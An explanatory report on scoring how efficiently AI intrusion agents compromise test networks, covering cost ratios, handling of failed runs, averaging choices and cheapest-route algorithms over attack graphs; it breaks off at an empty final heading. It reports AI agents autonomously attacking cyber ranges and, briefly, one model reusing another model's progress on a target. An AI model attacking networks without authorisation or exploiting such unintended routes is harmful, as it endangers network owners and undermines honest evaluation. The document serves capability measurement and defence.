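# Measuring how close an AI intrusion agent's route comes to the cheapest one

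## What the cost ratio measures

The cost ratio measures how efficiently an AI agent breaks into a computer network that evaluators have set up as a target. The evaluators add up what the agent used to reach its goal, in actions, minutes or some other unit, and divide the total by the least it could have used to reach the same goal. The best possible ratio is 1, and an agent with a ratio of 3 used three times as much as it needed to.

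### Agents, test networks and attack graphs

An AI intrusion agent is a large language model that uses software tools to pursue a goal inside someone else's network, such as controlling a particular machine or copying a particular file. The model only produces text. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual loop, in which the model writes a command, a second program or a person runs it on a computer that can reach the target, and the output is added to the text the model uses to choose its next command. The loop continues until the agent reaches the goal, gives up or runs out of budget.

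Human professionals do similar work in penetration testing, where a network's owner authorises an attack to find the network's weak points. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a broad search over everything an attacker might use, followed by a deeper pursuit of whatever looks promising, with constant decisions about which paths to drop. Language-model agents often make those decisions badly. Deng and colleagues examined 200 failed runs and attributed 16% of the failures to premature commitment, where the agent pursued one path before it had looked around and so missed easier ones. An agent with the same habit can still pass the test, but its route takes more effort than necessary.

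A cyber range is a network built only as a target for such attacks. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCyberRange*, built eight of them, with 156 internal machines in all, and software that restores everything to its original state between runs. Without that reset, a cost ratio can make a model look more efficient than it is. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports a case in which one model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had already made on the target.

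In a multi-machine range the goal usually lies several machines deep. The agent takes over a machine that faces the outside, finds something useful on it (a stored password, say), uses that to get into the next machine, and so on. An attack graph is a map of all the progress an attacker could make in this way. Singer and colleagues define it formally as G = (S, A, Sₒ, S_g), where

- S is the set of states, each of them something the attacker has gained, such as access to a web server;
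- A is the set of actions, a subset of S × S, so that each action is an arrow from one state to another;
- Sₒ is the set of initial states, from which an attack can begin;
- S_g is the set of goal states.

A successful path is then a sequence of states (s₀, s₁, …, sₙ) that includes every goal state. If there is only one goal, this is a path from the start to the goal. An "action" in this definition is a whole arrow on the map, which Singer and colleagues note consists of a sequence of commands. From here on, this report calls an arrow a "step" or an "edge" and uses "actions" for the number of separate things an agent does to complete it.

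The reference graph is the attack graph that evaluators hold for a test network and score agents against. Singer and colleagues drew theirs by hand, and for each network they also wrote out a minimal sequence of commands that completes the attack. This is a lot of work, because an attacker needs 246 tasks to obtain all the critical data in their replica of the network from the 2017 Equifax data breach. They used the graphs to find out where agents fail, but evaluators can also use a graph and a minimal solution to compute the cost ratio of the runs that succeed.

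According to a footnote, most of the paper's networks have only one successful path, so agents can differ in how much effort they waste but not in which route they take. Testing route choice requires a network with several successful routes.

The reference graph, which belongs to the evaluators, is also easy to confuse with the maps that agents make for themselves. The survey *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) describes many agents that keep a tree or graph of tasks and revise it as results come in. Such a map is the agent's working plan, and it may be wrong or incomplete.

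### The ratio as a formula

Suppose that every edge in the reference graph carries a weight, for instance the minutes that the step takes. The cost of a route is the sum of the weights on its edges, and the cheapest route is the one with the lowest sum. Then

cost ratio = (what the agent spent) ÷ (cost of the cheapest route)

or, in symbols, R = C / C\*, where C is the agent's cost and C\* is the minimum over all routes from the start to the goal. Both must be in the same unit. It makes no sense to divide an agent's minutes by the minutes of the route with the fewest actions.

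C includes the cost of wasted steps. In one run that Singer and colleagues describe, their own system broke into a web server on the Equifax-like network, found that it led nowhere, then broke into another and reached the databases from there. The first server was not on the route to the databases, but C still includes the cost of breaking into it. The ratio is defined only for runs that reach the goal, so failed runs need a separate rule. The cheapest route assumes full knowledge of the network, which the agent lacks and has to acquire at some cost as it goes.

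### Why a pass rate no longer separates the best agents

For a while, evaluators could distinguish agents by pass rate alone, without a cost ratio. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a range named The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to compromise. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The two pass rates differ, though ten attempts each is a small sample.

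On December 1, 2026, AISI published results from a much harder range, Zero Energy, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The range imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Pass or fail therefore still separates Sol from the two Astra models, but it can't show which Astra model is better.

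Twelve passes out of twelve are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true pass rate of about 78% or higher, and eleven out of eleven with a rate of about 76% or higher. There could be a real difference in reliability within those ranges, but the evaluators would need a great many more runs to find it, and each run takes most of a day or longer.

Runs that a pass mark treats as the same can differ a good deal in time and money. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage. The median for the older GPT-6 Astra was 42.6 hours and $429, about 2.8 times as long and 2.6 times as much money. Runs of the same model vary just as much. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, roughly a third of its own median on both counts.

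This is not yet the case everywhere. On the AgentCyberRange tasks that begin from a foothold inside the network, the best system that Liu and colleagues tested in June 2026 solved 31.7%, or 46.3% with easier instructions. Newer models would presumably do better, but on tests with so many failures the pass rate is still the first thing to look at. Even for these tests, Liu and colleagues want an evaluation to show which parts of an attack an agent can carry out, as well as how often it succeeds. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) makes a related case using a different kind of test, which scores agents on the individual weaknesses they find. The detailed scores exposed trade-offs that a pass-or-fail result would have hidden.

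One way to keep the pass rate useful is to make the test harder by limiting how many tokens the agent can use (a token is a fragment of text that the model reads or writes). AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task in its suite of shorter tasks. Without the limit, success rates are so high that the institute cannot calculate the trend it wants to track. The limit works, but it makes the pass rate a crude measure of token use, because an agent that passes with a tenth of the limit scores the same as one that uses nearly all of it.

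In *Big Enough to Break Out*, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) compared versions of PentestGPT, a penetration-testing agent, on three practice machines. Every version solved the machine that had several independent weaknesses and no single intended way in, so they used it to compare efficiency alone, with the outcome held constant. They measured efficiency by planning decisions, reasoning time, tokens, money and hours. On the other two machines, they scored partial progress and gave credit for any valid route, not just the expected one. Both choices apply directly to the cost ratio.

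Neither their comparison nor the Zero Energy medians include the minimum possible cost. If the fastest possible attack on that network takes 14 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's 15.4 hours is close to perfect. If it takes one hour, there is a great deal of room for improvement, and defenders should expect later models to be faster. Raw costs also can't be compared directly between networks. The successful attacks by Singer and colleagues' system took between 12 and 54 minutes on networks of 22 to 50 machines, but the 54-minute attack was not necessarily the least efficient, since it may have required more work. Dividing an attack's cost by that of the cheapest route addresses both problems, provided that the evaluators know what the cheapest route is.

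That proviso matters a great deal for a range like Zero Energy, which has no planted route and so no ready-made solution to use as the reference. Zorz also reports that a misconfigured router let the agents reach protected internal services without first compromising the outer machines, a step the designers had intended to be necessary. A reference graph drawn from the designers' plans would have lacked that shortcut, so an agent that used it could have scored better than the supposedly perfect 1.

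### An example network

An invented example, not based on any real range, illustrates the arithmetic with numbers small enough for a reader to check. The agent starts at S and tries to reach G. Between them are three positions, A, B and C, each of which can be thought of as control of a particular machine. The agent can go from S to any of the three, from any of the three to G, and from A to B. Each step has four measures: the number of actions it takes, the minutes it takes, the number of alerts it sets off in the defenders' monitoring, and its difficulty from 0 to 10.

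| Step | Actions | Minutes | Alerts | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S to A | 3 | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| A to G | 3 | 20 | 6 | 4 |
| S to B | 6 | 30 | 1 | 2 |
| B to G | 8 | 50 | 1 | 3 |
| S to C | 2 | 60 | 0 | 7 |
| C to G | 2 | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| A to B | 2 | 10 | 0 | 2 |

These seven steps form four routes, and each of four agents takes a different one. Each agent uses exactly what the table lists for its route, with no dead ends or repeated attempts, so any difference between the agents comes only from their routes. The comparison leaves out difficulty for now because difficulty scores may not add up the way minutes do.

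| Agent | Route | Actions | Minutes | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | S, A, G | 6 | 30 | 12 |
| Y | S, B, G | 14 | 80 | 2 |
| Z | S, C, G | 4 | 90 | 3 |
| W | S, A, B, G | 13 | 70 | 7 |

The lowest number in each column is the cost of the cheapest route under that weight: 4 actions, 30 minutes, and 2 alerts. These belong to three different routes, so which route is cheapest depends on the weight. Each ratio is an agent's number divided by the lowest number in the same column. Agent Y, for example, took 14 actions when 4 would have been enough, so its ratio for actions is 14 ÷ 4 = 3.50.

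| Agent | Cost ratio, actions | Cost ratio, minutes | Cost ratio, alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.50 | 1.00 | 6.00 |
| Y | 3.50 | 2.67 | 1.00 |
| Z | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| W | 3.25 | 2.33 | 3.50 |

All four agents pass a pass-or-fail test, but a different agent comes first in each of the columns for actions, minutes and alerts, and each of these winners comes last in another column. Z takes the fewest actions but the most time, X is the fastest but triggers the most alerts, and Y triggers the fewest alerts but takes the most actions. An evaluator who reports only one column therefore chooses, perhaps without noticing, which agent will look best. The rankings conflict even when the arithmetic is correct.

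Agent W does not rank first on any measure. It starts on X's route, turns off at the cross-link and finishes on Y's, so it has both the noisy start of X's route and the slow end of Y's.

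## Defining the ratio and counting failed runs

To use the formula R = C / C\*, evaluators must decide what to include in C (the agent's cost), how to treat runs that never reach the goal, and how to combine several runs into one figure. Each decision can change which agent ranks higher.

### What counts as the agent's cost

The agent's route can be measured by adding up the reference graph's weights for its steps, as if the agent had carried out each one exactly as the graph assumes. It can also be measured by adding up everything the agent spent, including on dead ends and repeated attempts. Both methods give the same answer for agents X, Y, Z and W in the example network, because those agents waste nothing.

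Real agents do waste effort, so the example needs a fifth agent, V. It follows the same route as Y, through B, but takes 21 actions and 120 minutes and sets off 6 alerts, where the graph lists 14, 80 and 2. If Cᵣ stands for the reference cost of the route an agent took, then

C / C\* = (Cᵣ / C\*) × (C / Cᵣ)

The route factor, Cᵣ / C\*, measures how much more the agent's route costs than the cheapest one. The execution factor, C / Cᵣ, measures how much more the agent spent on its route than that route required. Their product is the full cost ratio.

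| V's costs | Cheapest route | Route through B | V's total | Route factor | Execution factor | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 4 | 14 | 21 | 3.50 | 1.50 | 5.25 |
| Minutes | 30 | 80 | 120 | 2.67 | 1.50 | 4.00 |
| Alerts | 2 | 2 | 6 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

When the ratio counts actions, V's main problem is its route. Flawless execution would lower the ratio only from 5.25 to 3.50, whereas taking the route with the fewest actions, executed with the same inefficiency, would lower it to 1.50. When the ratio counts alerts, V took the best possible route, and the whole excess comes from how it carried out the steps. Evaluators who score only the route would miss the effect of execution and give V and Y the same score in every row.

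The full ratio is the better headline figure because it reflects everything the agent did. The two factors are useful for diagnosis, but they don't cleanly separate planning from execution, because a route includes only the steps that led to the goal and anything else the agent did counts toward the execution factor. Suppose an agent breaks into A in 3 actions, abandons it, and then follows Z's route through C in 4. Its route factor for actions is 1.00 and its execution factor is 7 ÷ 4 = 1.75, even though it carried out every step without error and its only mistake was going to A.

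An agent that recovers from such a detour has a high execution factor. The run fails if the agent uses up its context (the text a model can take into account at once) before it recovers, as Deng and colleagues describe.

### Turning the fraction over

If evaluators assign a failed run infinite cost, a single failure makes the average cost ratio infinite, however well the agent did on its other runs. They can avoid this by inverting the ratio to C\* / C, which lies between 0 and 1 for an agent that doesn't beat the reference and is 0 when C is infinite. The efficiency score is therefore C\* / C for a run that reaches the goal and 0 for a run that fails. V's efficiency score for minutes is 30 ÷ 120 = 0.25.

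Robotics researchers adopted the same solution in 2018. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, set out the recommendations of a working group on agents that find their way through buildings and other spaces. The group's main measure was Success weighted by Path Length, or SPL:

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

Here N is the number of runs, Sᵢ is 1 if run i succeeds and 0 if it fails, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path from the start to the goal, and pᵢ is the length of the path the agent took. If costs replace lengths, SPL is the average efficiency score. The length pᵢ counts all the agent's movement, including what *I2O2I-Nav* (2026), a navigation benchmark, describes as verification and recovery, so SPL corresponds to the full cost ratio, not the route factor.

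In Anderson and colleagues' examples, an agent that succeeds in half its runs, always by the shortest path, has an SPL of 0.5, and so does an agent that always succeeds but travels twice as far as necessary. An agent that succeeds half the time and travels twice as far as necessary has an SPL of 0.25. An SPL of 0.5 can therefore mean an unreliable agent or an inefficient one, and a network's owner would want to know which. Reporting the pass rate alongside SPL makes this clear. SPL equals the pass rate multiplied by the average efficiency of the successful runs, so the third number can be calculated from the other two.

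The working group also required the agent to announce that it has finished, and had evaluators judge its position and path at that moment. An agent that passes through the goal without noticing therefore fails. This rule has a large effect on results. In *StopWatch*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search an unfamiliar home for a named object. One agent came within 0.25 metres of the object in 76% of its attempts but succeeded in only 52%, mostly because it didn't recognise that it had arrived.

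Intrusion tests need a similar rule for where a route ends. An agent might copy the target file along with thousands of others without noticing, and keep searching for it. Evaluators can stop measuring the route when the agent has the file or when it announces success. Either is reasonable, but the cheapest route has to end at the same point as the agent's.

SPL is still widely used. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a key metric for robots that follow spoken or written directions. *Mine Odyssey* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied it to current frontier models, which had to visit lists of landmarks in order in Minecraft reconstructions of real places. Claude Opus 5 completed 35% of the 180 tasks at low effort and 51% at maximum effort. Its SPL tripled, from 7.8% to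 24.3%, because it also took much more direct paths, which the success rate doesn't measure.

### The bias from dropping failures

Reporting the pass rate and averaging the cost ratio over successful runs only is simpler, but it can rank agents wrongly because different agents succeed on different tasks. Suppose one agent breaks into an easy network with a ratio of 1.2 and fails on a hard one, while another breaks into both, with ratios of 1.2 and 4. Over successful runs, the first agent averages 1.2 and the second 2.6, so the second looks worse because it also got into the hard network. With failures counted as 0, their average efficiency scores are 0.42 and 0.54, which correctly ranks the second agent higher.

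The same thing happens in Cao and colleagues' results. Dividing each model's SPL by its success rate gives its average efficiency on the tasks it completed.

| Model | Success rate | SPL | Efficiency when successful | Mean path over all tasks (blocks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 85.6% | 53.7% | 0.628 | 1,033 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73.9% | 50.4% | 0.681 | 1,052 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26.7% | 16.9% | 0.634 | 620 |
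| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.9% | 11.6% | 0.486 | 1,327 |

On successful runs alone, Gemini 3.8 Flash scores slightly better than GPT-6 Astra. But Astra completed 154 tasks and Gemini 48, so at least 106 of Astra's successes came on tasks that Gemini failed, which were presumably harder. Claude Opus 5.5 has a clearer lead over Astra in this column and may be more efficient, but these averages can't show whether it is. To find out, evaluators would have to compare the two models on the tasks that both completed. That comparison is fair, but it discards data, and the set of shared tasks changes with each pair of agents.

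The last column is an even worse measure of efficiency. Gemini has the shortest average path by far, partly because a model that fails may not get very far from where it started. *I2O2I-Nav* also reports average path length, but doesn't rank agents by it for this reason. Intrusion tests have the same problem, since an agent that gives up after three commands has a very short route.

A limit on actions can produce the same bias within a single agent's results. If the shortest route takes 4 actions and evaluators stop every run at 40, no successful run can have a ratio above 10. If they lower the limit to 20, the highest possible ratio is 5. Slow successes become failures, so the average over the remaining successes improves even though the agent is the same. An average that counts failures as 0 cannot rise when evaluators lower the limit, assuming the agent doesn't change its behaviour in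 response.

### Known faults of SPL

Counting failures as 0 has its own drawbacks. In *ObjectNav Revisited*, Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues (2020) recommended SPL for robots that search for objects, but also listed its faults, which they thought experts understood and others might not. Nearly all of these faults apply to the efficiency score too.

An obvious complaint is that every failed run scores 0, regardless of how much progress the agent made. A robot that travels 30 metres and stops just short of the success zone scores the same as one that never moves. On AISI's 32-step range, an agent that completed 31 steps would score the same as one that completed none. *SimWorld Studio* (2026), a system that generates training environments for robots, also reports a variant called SoftSPL, which gives partial credit for progress toward the goal.

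Evaluators can do something similar with an attack graph by computing how much of the cheapest route's cost remains when the agent stops. In the example network, an agent that stops at A needs 3 more actions instead of the original 4, so it has made 25% progress. An agent that stops at B has made no progress, because continuing from B takes 8 actions, more than starting again from S. Yet it controls a machine inside the network, which would still matter to the network's owner. Partial credit is useful, but it is better to report it separately from the efficiency score.

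The zeros also make the average noisy. An agent that follows nearly the same path each time, with an efficiency of 0.8, but reaches the goal in only half its runs will score either about 0.8 or 0, with a standard deviation of 0.4. In general, if e is the efficiency and p the probability of success, the variance of one run's score is p(1 − p)e². Batra and colleagues give nearly this expression for the variance of the average, but averaging N independent runs should divide it by N. The variance is greatest when p is 0.5 and zero when p is 1, so the two Astra models' results on Zero Energy have none of this noise. A test with a pass rate of around a third has nearly the maximum variance, so evaluators need many more runs to estimate the average precisely.

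Because SPL measures distance, it also misses effort that doesn't lengthen the path, such as a robot turning on the spot. *ADAPT* (2026), a system that steers robots through unlit factories, reports one version of SPL that measures distance and another that counts actions. Any efficiency score covers only the unit that evaluators chose, so an agent may be wasting something the score doesn't measure.

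SPL's most important fault for comparing networks is that it penalizes the same number of extra actions more heavily when the optimal path is short. If an agent takes 10 extra actions on a network whose optimal path takes 4, its efficiency score is 4 ÷ 14 = 0.29. If the optimal path takes 40, the same 10 extra actions give a score of 40 ÷ 50 = 0.80. Batra and colleagues conclude that nobody should use SPL to compare results across datasets, or even across parts of one dataset whose optimal paths differ greatly in length.

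Dividing by C\* makes networks of different sizes comparable only if waste grows in proportion to the length of the cheapest route. Waste from failed attempts at each step probably does, but a fixed overhead, such as an initial look around the network, doesn't. The ratio is therefore safe for comparing two agents on the same network, but much less safe for concluding that an agent handled one network better than another. Also reporting the difference C − C\*, which is 10 actions in both cases above, helps readers see what happened.

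Liu and colleagues raise a more basic objection in *StopWatch*. Only an agent that already knows where the goal is can take the shortest path, and their task is to find the goal. They leave SPL out of their main results. In an appendix, they also score each agent against the path taken by a program that explores systematically until it finds the object. Their own system's score rises from 36.5% to 50.7% against this more forgiving reference, and the other systems' scores rise too.

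The same objection applies to intrusion agents. A skilled attacker who starts without a map would be the fairer reference for judging an agent's decisions. The cheapest route is still the right reference for estimating how much cheaper attacks could become, because a later agent might guess well or start out knowing more about the network.

### Scoring in planning competitions

Researchers who build automated planners use almost the same score. A planner is a program that takes a full description of a problem and searches for a sequence of actions that solves it. The International Planning Competition's *Evaluation schema* for 2008 gave each planner 30 minutes per problem. In a track that accepted any valid plan but gave lower-cost plans higher scores, a planner's score on each problem was the cost of the best plan divided by the cost of its own plan. The planner with the highest total score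 won. Fišer and Pommerening's *International Planning Competition 2023 Classical Tracks* (2023) reports the same formula for 2018 and 2023, though the 2011 and 2014 competitions used a different one.

A planner that finishes within the 30 minutes is scored only on the cost of its plan, not on how long it took to find it. The competition score is therefore the inverse of the route factor, whereas SPL is the inverse of the full cost ratio. The objection about searching doesn't apply either, since planners know the whole problem from the start.

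An unsolved problem scores 0, but because the scores are added up, success on other problems can make up for it. Scorpion Maidu, a joint winner in 2023, had the highest total, 71.86, but scored 0 in one of the seven problem families. The best planner in that family scored 14.14 there but had less than half of Scorpion Maidu's total. Similarly, an intrusion agent could have the highest average efficiency score while failing on every network of a particular design, which is a reason to publish the scores for each network as well as the average.

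The competition's organisers can't always find the best possible plan, so the 2008 rules allowed them to use the best plan that they or any competing planner had found. Seipp, in *Planner Metrics Should Satisfy Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives*, shows with a small example why this is a mistake. Planner A solves two problems at costs of 5 and 4, and planner B solves them at costs of 4 and 5. The best known costs are 2 and 4, and the 4 comes from A's own plan. A's total is 2/5 + 4/4 = 1.4 and B's is 2/4 + 4/5 = 1.3, so A wins. Then planner C enters and solves the second problem at a cost of 1, which lowers the totals to 0.65 for A and 0.70 for B. B now ranks above A, although neither has changed its plans.

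The reversal can't happen if the reference is the true optimum from the start, because no later agent can lower it. Taitler, Alford and colleagues (2024), in *The 2023 International Planning Competition*, agree that the reference should be independent of the participants. The organisers found optimal plans for most problems and used a participant's plan as the reference in only a few cases. Evaluators of intrusion agents should always compute C\* from the reference graph, not from the best route an agent has found so far.

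### When an agent beats the reference

Suppose the reference graph gives 4 actions as the minimum, but an agent finds an unplanned shortcut, like the one on Zero Energy, and reaches the goal in 2. Its cost ratio is 0.5 and C\* / C is 2. SPL would score this run 1, because the term max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ) in its formula caps every run at 1. *ADAPT* justifies the cap as a way to absorb small discrepancies between the computed path and the path the robot travelled. That is sensible in robotics, where a path one centimetre shorter than the computed minimum is a rounding error.

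In an intrusion test, a ratio below 1 probably means that the agent found a shortcut the designers missed. The cap hides this by giving that agent the same score as one that took the designers' best route. It also hides that the other agents' scores are too high. If the designers' best route takes 4 actions but 2 are enough, an agent that took 8 scores 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5 when it should score 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25.

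It is better to keep the cap in the efficiency score, because without it one shortcut could cancel out a failure. Scores of 2 and 0, for example, average 1, the same as a perfect record. Evaluators can publish each run's uncapped cost ratio next to the score and treat any ratio clearly below 1 as a reason to correct the reference graph. After a correction, they have to rescore every agent, including those tested earlier. Rankings may change, as they did in Seipp's example, but here the change corrects an error and won't recur once the graph contains the true minimum.

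### A score for capability

Khurana and Jain (2025), in *SoK*, propose a different kind of efficiency score for security agents, in this case agents that find weaknesses and also repair them. They multiply a score for results by a score for efficiency, so that an efficient failure earns nothing. Efficiency here refers to how much capability an agent uses. Evaluators rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much planning, memory, tool use and so on a task requires and how much the agent deploys. If r is the required level and d the deployed level, the score for each capability is

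- exp(−β(d − r)) when d is at least r, where β sets how severe the penalty is;
- d / r when d is less than r.

A weighted average over the capabilities gives the agent's overall efficiency. Khurana and Jain suggest a β of about ln 2 for planning, reasoning that an extra level roughly doubles the cost and so should halve the score. An agent that plans at level 4 when level 2 would do then scores 0.25. Its cost is also about four times what was needed, so its ordinary efficiency score would be 0.25 as well. With this β, the penalty for overkill is the inverse cost ratio expressed in levels.

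Unlike the cost ratio, the capability score penalises an agent for using less of a capability than the task's rating calls for. An agent that deploys level 2 on a task rated 4 scores 0.5 for that capability even if it succeeds, but its success suggests that the task didn't need level 4. The ratings also depend on judgement, while evaluators can compute a route's cost from a graph. The capability score makes more sense for work such as repairing software, where there is no graph from which to compute a minimum cost.

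SPL multiplies success by efficiency within each run, so a failed run scores zero however efficient it was. If evaluators instead average efficiency over all tasks and then multiply by average success, an agent can raise its score by being efficient on the tasks it fails.

### Which average to use

Even when every run succeeds, the ranking of agents can depend on which average is used. Suppose an erratic agent has cost ratios of 1 and 9 on two networks, and a steady agent has 3 on both.

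| | Erratic agent (1 and 9) | Steady agent (3 and 3) | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost ratio | 5.00 | 3.00 | Steady |
| Mean efficiency score | 0.56 | 0.33 | Erratic |
| Geometric mean of cost ratios | 3.00 | 3.00 | Tie |

The mean cost ratio depends mostly on an agent's worst runs, and the mean efficiency score mostly on its best. If the erratic agent's ratio of 9 became 18, its mean ratio would rise from 5 to 9.5, but its mean efficiency score would fall only from 0.56 to 0.53. Someone who pays for the runs has reason to prefer the mean ratio, at least if the networks are of similar size. The mean efficiency score is more useful to a defender who worries about how efficient an attack might be, because a single perfect run is dangerous even if the agent's other runs are poor.

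With the geometric mean, which for two runs is the square root of the product of their ratios, a doubled cost in one run and a halved cost in another cancel out. The geometric mean of the cost ratios also equals the geometric mean of the route factors times that of the execution factors, which isn't generally true of ordinary means.

The geometric mean's greatest advantage is that the reference cancels out when two agents attack the same networks. In Seipp's example, planner A's costs multiply to 5 × 4 = 20 and planner B's to 4 × 5 = 20, so they tie whether or not planner C takes part. An error in the reference graph would change both agents' averages by the same factor, so it would not affect their ranking.

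For the same reason, evaluators who only want to compare two agents don't need a reference. *Guided Reasoning in LLM-Driven Penetration Testing Using Structured Attack Trees* (2025) compares the number of queries two penetration-testing agents send to their language models. On three of the practice machines, the older agent needed 112 to 165 queries per machine, and the newer one needed 50 to 70% fewer. The older agent therefore needed two to three times as many queries, whatever the minimum is.

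However, a single failed run, scored as 0, makes the geometric mean 0, and if evaluators leave failures out, they bring back the bias in favour of agents that succeed only on easy networks. The geometric mean is the best choice for a test like Zero Energy, with the pass rate reported beside it. Where agents fail often, the mean efficiency score with failures counted as 0 is safer, even though it is noisy and gives erratic agents generous scores.

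## Finding the cheapest route in the attack graph

Evaluators need C\*, the cost of the cheapest route, to compute a cost ratio. On the example network, a reader can find it by listing the four routes and picking the one with the lowest total. *HARMer* (2020), a system that automates attacks on test networks, similarly generates every path from the attacker to the target and selects the shortest, but its small demonstration network had only three paths. Listing every route quickly becomes impractical on larger networks. For example, a graph of an attack with 20 successive stages and two possible steps at each stage has only 40 steps but 2²⁰ routes, or just over a million.

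### Dijkstra's algorithm

In 1959, Edsger Dijkstra published a method that finds the cheapest route without listing all the others. Its estimate for each position is the lowest cost found so far for getting there from the start. In each round, the algorithm picks the position with the lowest estimate that isn't yet final and makes that estimate final. It then lowers the estimate for any other position that can be reached more cheaply by a step from there. On the example network, the estimates in minutes change as follows, with final values in bold.

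| Round | Position made final | A | B | C | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S, at 0 | 10 | 30 | 60 | none yet |
| 2 | A, at 10 | **10** | 20 | 60 | 30 |
| 3 | B, at 20 | **10** | **20** | 60 | 30 |
| 4 | G, at 30 | **10** | **20** | 60 | **30** |

In round 2, the algorithm finds that going to B through A takes 20 minutes instead of 30, and it gets its first estimate for G, 30 minutes. In round 3, going on from B to G would take 20 + 50 = 70 minutes, so the estimate for G stays at 30. In round 4, G has the lowest remaining estimate, so C\* is 30. The algorithm never processes the step from C to G, because getting to C already takes 60 minutes. To recover the route, evaluators record which step produced each estimate and trace back from G to A to S.

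An estimate can become final because any other route to that position would have to pass through another position whose estimate is at least as high. In round 2, for instance, a detour to A would begin by going to B or C, which takes 30 or 60 minutes. This reasoning requires that no step reduces the total, which is true whether the total counts actions, minutes or alerts.

The algorithm has to continue until G is final, even if it has already found a route there. When the weights are alerts, it first finds a route to G through C, with a total of 3 alerts, and only in the next round finds the route through B, which has 2. Evaluators run it once for each kind of weight. They can also run it backwards from G to get the lowest total weight from every position to G, which they need to give partial credit to failed agent runs.

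### Steps that need several things at once

Dijkstra's algorithm assumes that an attacker who holds one position can take any step that leads out of it. Many real steps have several requirements, such as a password and a connection to the machine that accepts it. *AEGIS* (Tung, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that plans attacks for cyber defence exercises, records for each exploit the machines an attacker must already control and the network connections it needs. In a graph with such steps, the cheapest attack may be a subgraph that branches and rejoins rather than a single line of steps.

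Suppose breaking into host H costs 10. From H, the attacker can obtain two credentials, at costs of 2 and 3. The last step needs both credentials and costs 1. The whole attack costs 10 + 2 + 3 + 1 = 16, but two plausible methods give a different answer.

| Method | Calculation | C\* | Cost ratio of a perfect agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat one credential as enough | 10 + 2 + 1 | 13 | 1.23 |
| Price each credential separately | (10 + 2) + (10 + 3) + 1 | 26 | 0.62 |
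| Count every step once | 10 + 2 + 3 + 1 | 16 | 1.00 |

The first method, plain Dijkstra, makes a perfect agent look wasteful. The second method counts H twice, an error that is harder to notice. It gives a ratio of exactly 1 to an agent that wastes 10 and 0.62 to an agent that wastes nothing, so evaluators may look for a shortcut that doesn't exist.

In 1977, Donald Knuth generalised Dijkstra's algorithm to steps with several preconditions. *The Generalized A\* Architecture* (2011) describes his method as a way to find the "lightest derivation" of a statement from rules. In an intrusion, a statement is something the attacker has gained, and a rule is a step that gains more. Like Dijkstra's algorithm, Knuth's finalises costs from lowest to highest, but it considers a step only once the costs of all its preconditions are final. It works if a step's total cost never falls when a precondition's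 cost rises, and is never lower than the cost of any one precondition.

In the example, the algorithm finalizes H at 10 and the credentials at 12 and 13, then gives the goal a cost of 12 + 13 + 1 = 26, which again counts H twice. Knuth's method is exact when the branches have nothing in common, so 26 would be right if the credentials came from two different hosts that cost 10 each. But the method counts all the steps leading to each precondition separately, and an attacker who has broken into H doesn't need to break in again.

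That is true only if the attacker keeps its access. Tung and colleagues tested an existing coding agent that lost its connection to a compromised machine eight times over three runs and repeated the same exploit each time. They say that, in their experience, skilled testers stabilise the connection first. The reference graph should count H once and include any cost of stabilising access. The repeated break-ins should count in the agent's execution factor instead.

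Running Knuth's algorithm and then removing duplicates gives 16 in the example, but it doesn't always find the cheapest attack. Suppose each credential can be obtained without H at a cost of 8, or from H at a cost of 1, and breaking into H still costs 10. The algorithm considers each credential separately, so it obtains both without H (8 each, against 11 through H). The total is 8 + 8 + 1 = 17, with no duplicates to remove. Breaking into H and taking both credentials costs only 10 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 13, because the cost of breaking into H is counted once for both.

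With many shared hosts, an algorithm may have to consider a very large number of combinations. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) proves that the problem is NP-hard. This means that a method guaranteed to be fast on every graph would also solve many other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. The proof shows that such a method could decide whether a logical formula can be true. The result holds even when every step has the same cost and the only connections are "any of these" and "all of these".

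*Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (2026) reports a similar result for a game between a defender and an attacker. Finding the optimal solution becomes weakly NP-hard when the graph allows both "any of" and "all of" parallel branches. "Weakly" means the difficulty depends on large numbers in the problem, so it may be manageable when the costs are small whole numbers.

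### Exact answers for graphs with shared steps

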